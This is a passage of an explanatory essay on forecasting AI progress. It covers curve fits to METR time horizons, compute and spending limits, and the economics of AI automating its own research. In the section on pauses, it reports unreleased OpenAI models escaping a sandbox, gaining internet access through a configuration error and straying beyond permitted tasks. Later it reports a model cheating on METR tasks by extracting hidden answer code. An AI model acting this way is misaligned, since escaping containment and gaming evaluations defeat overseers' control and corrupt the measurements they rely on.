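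Counting the curve's error in minutes lets it miss the older models by a large factor. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, scored 109. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of twice that, a little over 200 minutes. A logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection point, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, puts GPT-4 at about five seconds in March 2023. That is too low by a factor of around 70 but adds almost nothing to an error counted in minutes.

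Later models soon passed the ceiling. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 289 minutes in a measurement METR published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The preprint's data stop at the model before Opus 4.5. This score is the fairest comparison because METR used the original tasks, but it isn't conclusive by itself, since the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

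Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is stronger evidence, although METR measured it on the new suite, which raised the scores of recent models by between 7 and 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the full 55 percent would put it at a little over five hours. Opus 4.6 is still at more than double that level, and the low end of its interval is close to the raised ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least three times the raised ceiling.

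*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Alexander, puts this fit first in a list of S-curves that people used to predict a slowdown too early. The fit deserves that place, but the people who proposed it were more careful than the ranking implies. They called continued exponential growth plausible, said that data alone could not rule out either view, and wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

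METR's original exponential trend also gave too low a forecast, as the logistic curve did. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onward, it would have reached about four hours in February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap comes from the new tasks and the noise at the top of the suite.

### Growth built from several S-curves

Ge and colleagues offered a second model, which has a better argument behind it. They suggested that recent progress came from two technologies whose effects multiply. One is the base model, which improves with more training data and greater size. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In their equation,

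horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

where c1 and c2 are constants, and reasoning counts as zero for models without that training. When base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, the fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

They also tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines for the two components. The table gives the mean squared errors they report, and its last column gives the square root of each, which is the size of a typical error in minutes.

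| Curve | What the fit tried to get right | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizon in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | Success on each task | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, splines | Success on each task | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | Success on each task | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

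The second column explains much of the logistic curves' apparent lead. The single logistic ranks first on a score that only it was fitted to minimise. The last row is even stronger evidence that the fitting method affects the results. With its reasoning term set close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it should be able to score at least as well. It scores far worse, so the fitting method can matter more to these numbers than the shape of the curve.

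Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair, because the models optimise different things and their own have more adjustable constants. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, which doesn't show how well the curves forecast. For example, Nagy and colleagues found that Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well but forecast future costs badly.

They also prove a theorem about multiplying S-curves. Suppose three curves each grow at the same rate until they reach their own inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows at three times that rate. As the curves flatten one after another, the product's growth slows to about twice the rate of a single curve, then to about the same rate, and then stops.

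In this version, percentage growth can only slow down. But the doubling times METR measured got shorter, from 196 days over the whole series to 89 days since 2024. A product of S-curves can speed up only if a new curve switches on partway, as reasoning does in the fitted equation. The theorem is therefore a much better description of how such growth ends than of the past few years.

The two-part forecast is also harder to test than the single curve. It predicted nothing unusual until mid-2026, when METR's old suite stopped giving usable readings. After the forecast's inflection point, reasoning could at most double its contribution, so METR's November finding of continued exponential growth on checkable tasks counts against the predicted date. However, a few months is a short time to detect a bend in the curve.

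The predicted dates were wrong, but one conclusion still holds. If progress comes from a handful of techniques that each eventually stop producing gains, it will stop unless researchers find new ones, and fitting a curve to past data cannot show whether they will. Ge and colleagues leave that question to AI specialists, whereas Kurzweil is confident that a new paradigm always arrives.

### Epoch AI's test on later data

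Hindcasting gives a fairer comparison of curves, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used it on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure:

- a single straight line;
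- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line that could change slope once, at a date the data chose;
- five curves that bend upwards more and more strongly, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote.

If the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, the growth appears as a straight line on both the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon. "Acceleration" here therefore means that the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Exponential growth on either scale corresponds to double-exponential growth in minutes, which is the curve Kurzweil prefers.

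Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, checked its predictions for later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It did this with the data arranged in four ways, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across them, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate or curve shape.

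For the two-part model, the steeper slope after the jump suggests that developers were still finding ways to improve the reasoning technique, whereas a single jump would fit a temporary boost from it. Both results are consistent with an S-curve that was still in its steep part in early 2026.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suspects developers have not trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of pace.

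Epoch AI's test did not include a logistic curve. Only the two options built from separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown, and neither levels off at a ceiling. The test is good evidence that progress had sped up by early 2026, but it doesn't compare continued growth with an approaching limit. Adding a logistic curve might not have helped much, because six months is usually too short to distinguish it from an exponential before the logistic curve starts to bend.

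A more recent measurement also shows acceleration, but inside one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which has its own version of the ECI. The score on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

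The result also depends on which models one includes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors) that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with the best models elsewhere, rather than from the whole frontier moving faster.

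### Three minutes to thirty

On METR's chart, every tenfold rise in the horizon has the same height. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard for AI.

In METR's equation, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve fitted to the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. They also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the suite is, on average, barely harder for an AI than a task of a few minutes.

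Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their estimates scored better than those from a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. The gain came mainly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

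They also found that a system's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so six runs provide well under six observations' worth of information. If the attempts were independent, a system's runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83 percent of the time.

None of this overturns the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. When they plotted their own estimates of ability without converting them into minutes, the points matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling. METR's line therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

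The time labels on tasks matter more when someone extrapolates the trend. A forecast that AI will handle month-long projects by a certain date assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. The horizon could jump from a week to a month after a modest improvement if month-long projects are only slightly harder for an AI than week-long ones, or it could stall while ability keeps rising at its usual rate if they are much harder.

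### Success on real research

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and are marked automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is very small and biased. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. It also notes that its human times are those of a newcomer to the project, and that an experienced colleague would often be faster.

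Witkin's conclusion is too strong when applied to growth, because a biased measure can still show change if its bias stays constant. But models may be improving faster on checkable tasks than on others, as Epoch AI warns about its own results. The three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers. Developers can therefore train models directly for such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success.

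Some evidence now comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates the share of the company's own research tasks that AI agents completed without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of tasks that involved launching one.

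Naam argues that the company's data refute the famous charts. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous allowance for badly specified tasks. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long as these. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extending METR's chart would predict.

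The same figures imply much faster growth in the 50 percent horizon than in the 80 percent horizon. Applying METR's equation to the two rows of the table, with each range treated as a single length in its middle, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It therefore doubles roughly every five months, faster than METR's original trend. By the same rough calculation, the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

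Both can be true because success now falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. Agents got much better at long tasks, but by this calculation their failure rate on short ones hardly changed. The calculation extrapolates far from two data points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, the 50 and 80 percent horizons seem to have separated on OpenAI's real tasks, whereas METR reports that its own follow very similar trends. The 50 percent horizon would matter more to a company that can check an agent's work and try again, and the 80 percent horizon to one that needs to rely on the result.

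There is hardly any trend to extrapolate yet for work that depends on judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A growth rate can't be calculated from a score of zero, and models could improve a good deal at designing evaluations before they produced one that the staff found useful.

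## What could slow or speed AI progress

A curve fitted to past AI models gives little warning of a change in pace. A forecaster can learn more from what developers need to build better models: money, chips, electricity, data and improved algorithms. Each input has its own growth rate and limits. Algorithms are a special case because AI has started to help improve them.

### Five inputs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects growth estimates for several of these inputs, many of them from Epoch AI. The table combines these estimates with company spending figures and an International Energy Agency projection for electricity.

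| Input | Growth | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | about 77% a year | The cash their businesses bring in |
| World computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | Spending, and late delivery of data centres |
| Electricity used by all data centres | about 15% a year, projected to 2030 | Grid connections and local opposition |
| Training data | no reliable estimate | Human-written text, and tasks that no program can mark |
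| Efficiency of algorithms | 3- to 10-fold a year | Computing power for experiments |

Computing capacity has grown faster than chips have improved. Chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so capacity can grow 3.3-fold in a year only if companies also spend about 2.2 times as much on chips as they did the year before.

Electricity use grows more slowly because AI is still a small part of what data centres do and newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025 the agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. The world can generate that much, but supplying individual sites is difficult because a large AI site can need as much power as a city, and a new grid connection can take years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a count of at least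 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They can make more data, but this works much better for some subjects than for others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write a large number of maths problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and use them to train its successor. Developers also build virtual environments in which a model can practise a task repeatedly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. Neither method helps much when nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good.

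An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same ability with half the computing power. Most estimates put the gain in efficiency at around threefold a year, but a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, which covers every stage of training, is tenfold. The uncertainty is large because researchers usually infer efficiency from the progress that growth in computing power doesn't account for, and developers have published little about their computing power since 2024.

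### Spending as a share of the world economy

After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. That total has hardly changed since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the sum of their October guidance at $720–740 billion.

If investment kept growing by 77 percent a year, after nine years it would reach

$725 billion × 1.77^9 = $124 trillion

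The world currently produces about $120 trillion a year. If the four companies' annual investment kept growing at this rate, it would equal all current investment worldwide, including in houses, roads and power stations, within six or seven years, long before it reached $120 trillion. The growth rate therefore has to fall within a few years, whatever happens to AI.

The companies' own finances could slow AI progress sooner. According to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), their cash from operations exceeded their investment by $144 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026, the difference was only $1 billion, because investment had risen 93 percent to $497 billion while cash from operations had risen 24 percent to $498 billion.

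In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft still had cash left over. The four can borrow or sell shares, and have begun to do both on a large scale, but this makes them depend on investors. After the October results, investors cut the value of large technology companies by almost $900 billion.

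LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Even that would be only about 59 percent above the midpoint of the four companies' 2026 guidance, which implies slower growth. Supply is a constraint as well as money. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

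AI revenue could raise the financial limit on investment. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48 percent over the year and Amazon's by 39 percent, and AI developers' revenue is growing roughly threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's data. If customers' spending keeps growing at these rates, the companies can invest much more before they run out of willing lenders. Investment growth would still have to slow eventually, because customers' spending is also limited by world output.

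### A slowdown without a ceiling

Slower growth in spending alone would slow AI progress, because AI ability seems to rise with the logarithm of the resources behind it. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points to a model's ECI score, so steady gains require exponential growth in resources, just as steady growth in transistor counts required ever more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5, which means 4.5 points for each doubling of computing power and 15 points for each tenfold increase. They treat a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. The yearly gain is then

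6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in efficiency)

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The table applies the formula to that trend and to two slower ones. Its last column uses Naam's rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the 80 percent time horizon.

| Case | Training compute | Efficiency | ECI points a year | Horizon doublings a year |
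|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 17 | 3.4 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | 3-fold | 10 | 1.9 |
| Research effort slows as well | 1.49-fold | 1.49-fold | 5 | 1.0 |

The figure in the first row is only slightly above the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured, which is some evidence that the formula is roughly right. It may be too high because bigger models also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. If so, the slope of 6.5 overstates the effect of computing power.

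In the second row, companies spend the same amount every year and get more computing power only because chips improve. The third row assumes that algorithms also improve more slowly, because flat budgets would slow the growth of research. In that case, progress falls to less than a third of its recent pace.

None of these cases has a ceiling. Even in the last row, the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, doubling once a year. A forecaster who saw the bend and fitted an S-curve to it would wrongly conclude that AI was approaching a maximum.

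Some of the recent growth in training compute cannot last. Training compute has grown faster than the world's total AI chip capacity, which is possible only while developers give a growing share of that capacity to their biggest models or train them for longer.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers can also slow down on purpose. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

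In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late in September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

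The two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were too short to change the long-term trend much. At 15 ECI points a year, even a complete halt for all 25 days would reduce progress by about one point. A developer can recover part of that afterwards, since the chips it ordered keep arriving during a pause. Shelving a release affects capability even less, because the company can still use the model for its own research.

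A longer or wider slowdown would affect progress more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist also hopes the industry will slow down, even as the company described how AI had sped up its research. Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has gone further and called for a pause until AI security is much better.

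Supporting a slowdown is easier than starting one, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a country can give up a working technology, but it took a law and more than twenty years. So far, AI pauses have followed particular accidents and ended once the company fixed the faults. Pauses would significantly limit progress if governments enforced them or accidents became frequent.

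### When AI does the research

AI could also speed up its own progress by taking over AI research. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that his argument assumes each AI system can design a better one.

Machines repeatedly designing better machines doesn't by itself produce an intelligence explosion. In another post from the Princeton series on the singularity, CITP considers the possibility that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of machine intelligence. Intelligence after time T would then be roughly T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Chess programs show such diminishing returns, and CITP finds it plausible that machine design does too.

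Economists usually express the returns to research as a number, r. Each time the total research done on a technology doubles, its efficiency doubles r times. If AI does all the research on its own software and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

To double efficiency once more, these researchers have to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r). They also work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

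2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 3.1 years | 1 year |
| 1 | equally long | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 119% as long | 12 years | 70 years |

With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. At 1.2 the doublings would reach infinity after about four and a half years, though in reality the software would hit some limit of efficiency first. With r below 1, AI researchers keep making progress but each doubling takes longer, and without more chips the loop gradually runs down. (This is the W^p model of feedback again, with p equal to 2 − 1/r.)

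Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 analysis, with 1.2 in the middle. Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1 for AI because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort to improve it both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

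The same ratio, r, calculated from Bloom and colleagues' figures, is 5 for transistor counts and 0.3 for the whole American economy. Transistor counts never grew explosively despite their high r, because a high r has that effect only when a technology can do the research that improves it, and chips could not design better chips without people.

### Experiments need computers

The calculation above assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI research also needs experiments, which run on the same scarce chips as the models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and that experiments used most of the rest. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

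The size of this effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about a third of the cost of developing a leading model was researchers' pay. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input's share of the cost reflects how much it contributes. In that case, doubling the number of researchers while experiments stay the same raises research effort by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) is 1.26), and the loop sustains itself only if r is above 3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last instead of 11 percent less time.

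The main reply to this objection is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, the threshold for r goes back to 1. But some improvements work only in very large models. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers may not discover such improvements through small experiments, and may be unable to benefit from them without more computing power. The one direct attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

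Adding more AI researchers also brings diminishing returns. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. The agents finished a given amount of work faster, but adding more than a small number of them did little to help solve harder problems. In the general research equation, this means the exponent m is well below 1.

AI may also speed up only part of the work of developing AI. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49.5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI works on the parts it is good at and then slows.

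### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining loop in terms that a company could measure. They multiply r, which they put at 1, by the 6.5 ECI points gained from efficiency and by the extra research that each point makes possible. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each additional point to make research more than about 15 percent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

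They compared this threshold with the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold improvement.

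Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is exaggerated, and it covers only people's work, not the computing power for experiments. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, the 9 percent drops to about 3 percent, a fifth of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

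These are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest gains may be larger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But the company had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

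By November that had begun to change. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's stock market filing says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks based on the published version that Anthropic has already crossed it.

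METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It has also been rising as new models arrive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's own documents put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and later at about 1.7.

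METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but its figures suggest that something already holds research back. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had not quite doubled. Some of that gap must come from exaggeration, because the productivity figure rests on informal polls, and some from the short time staff had used the newest model. The rest is what one would expect if experiments and computing power limit the pace of research.

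Twelve times was also double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, a doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold only if the new model scored no more than about five ECI points above the old one. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because Anthropic has not released the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised that the company would publish its own report in the following weeks. He defended hiding much of METR's evidence, saying it would show competitors how to go faster.

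METR's finding and Naam's estimate can both be right. METR measured progress at a company whose computing power and staff were growing quickly, whereas a self-sustaining loop has to speed up without growth in either. AI could therefore double the pace of research while research still depended on more chips every year, in which case a slowdown in spending would slow AI research too.

Forecasts that rely on the loop differ mostly in what they expect of AI researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress takes more resources, as one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at simple sums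 to solving famous open problems.

In a September paper, more than 20 researchers, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also consider rapid automation possible. They write that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would be carrying out research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. These extrapolations are uncertain because, as Nguyen and Fithian warned, nobody knows how much harder such long projects are for AI. Naam's figures from OpenAI's real research, where the 80 percent horizon grew slowly, suggest slower automation.

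There is reasonably good evidence of a strong acceleration at Anthropic, but little good evidence that the feedback loop can already sustain itself. Measuring how much each new model adds to research, with computing power held fixed, would be far more informative than adding another point to a capability chart.

### Thinkism

Even a very successful loop would produce only better AI, and results in other fields depend on more than intelligence. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. In *Thinkism*, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in 2045, and he predicts that "not much" would happen the next day.

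Kelly's reason is that science needs data nobody has yet. Thinking about the existing literature will not reveal how cells age, because nobody has run the experiments that would show it. Many of those experiments cannot be hurried, since cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A superintelligent AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it would still have to wait for the results.

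One of Kelly's readers replied that scientists increasingly experiment on simulations, so running a simulation is itself a kind of thinking. Kelly had already granted that simulations can run very fast, but someone has to test them against the real systems they represent, which takes time.

Protein research supports both views. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape, and it can now predict in minutes a structure that could take a laboratory years to determine. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, so AI replaced further experiments only after people had done a great many.

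Kelly's objection is strongest in fields where experiments are slow and data are scarce. A trial that has to show whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever its designer is. Mathematics needs no experiments, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly there. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers and may finish in hours or weeks. Kelly's argument cannot rule out an intelligence explosion in software, but it gives a good reason to expect medicine and manufacturing to follow much more slowly.

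## Choosing a growth curve for an AI forecast

AI research, medicine and manufacturing may each follow a different curve, so a forecaster has to decide what to measure before deciding how it will grow. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the measure, the level it has to reach and the starting date.
2. Model the parts of the process that people understand.
3. Use a default assumption for the rest.
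4. Give weights to several curves instead of picking one.
5. Write down in advance which observations would change the weights.

### One scenario, several grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario includes enough numbers to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The first estimate was also 75 percent when they averaged all the predictions individually instead of grouping them by category.

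Naam finds a much larger error: he calculates that the scenario overstates the length of task that AI can reliably complete in real research by more than 100-fold. Yet in November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by the amount forecast in the scenario for five months later. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities, so whether AI is "on track" depends on which quantity is measured.

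Even a single measure needs detailed rules. METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A forecast of the time horizon should state whether METR must count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or throw it out.

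Some forecasters define milestones by what a company would give up to keep using AI, rather than by task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody can observe that choice directly, but companies can survey their staff about smaller sacrifices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and a research team includes more than software engineers, but repeating it every few months would show whether the milestone was getting closer.

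### A default for what nobody understands

Spending is the easiest input to AI progress to model. The world economy is too small for investment to keep growing at its 2026 pace into the early 2030s, so forecasters can be almost certain that spending growth will slow, whatever their views on AI. That would slow progress but not stop it, as long as algorithms kept improving.

Other parts are much harder to forecast. Researchers keep finding ways around shortages of data, but nobody knows how long they can continue, or why models improve so regularly as they get bigger. For a process like this, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's rule, the assumption that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander gives the example of two geysers. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely from one that last erupted 100,000 years ago, but quite likely from one that erupted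 ten minutes ago.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Most people date the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when Alexander wrote in May 2026. It will end within two years if its total life is less than nine years, in which case more than seven ninths of that life has already passed. At a random moment the chance of this is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. In general, a trend of age t ends within s more years with probability

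s / (t + s)

This reaches one half when s equals t, so the median is seven more years.

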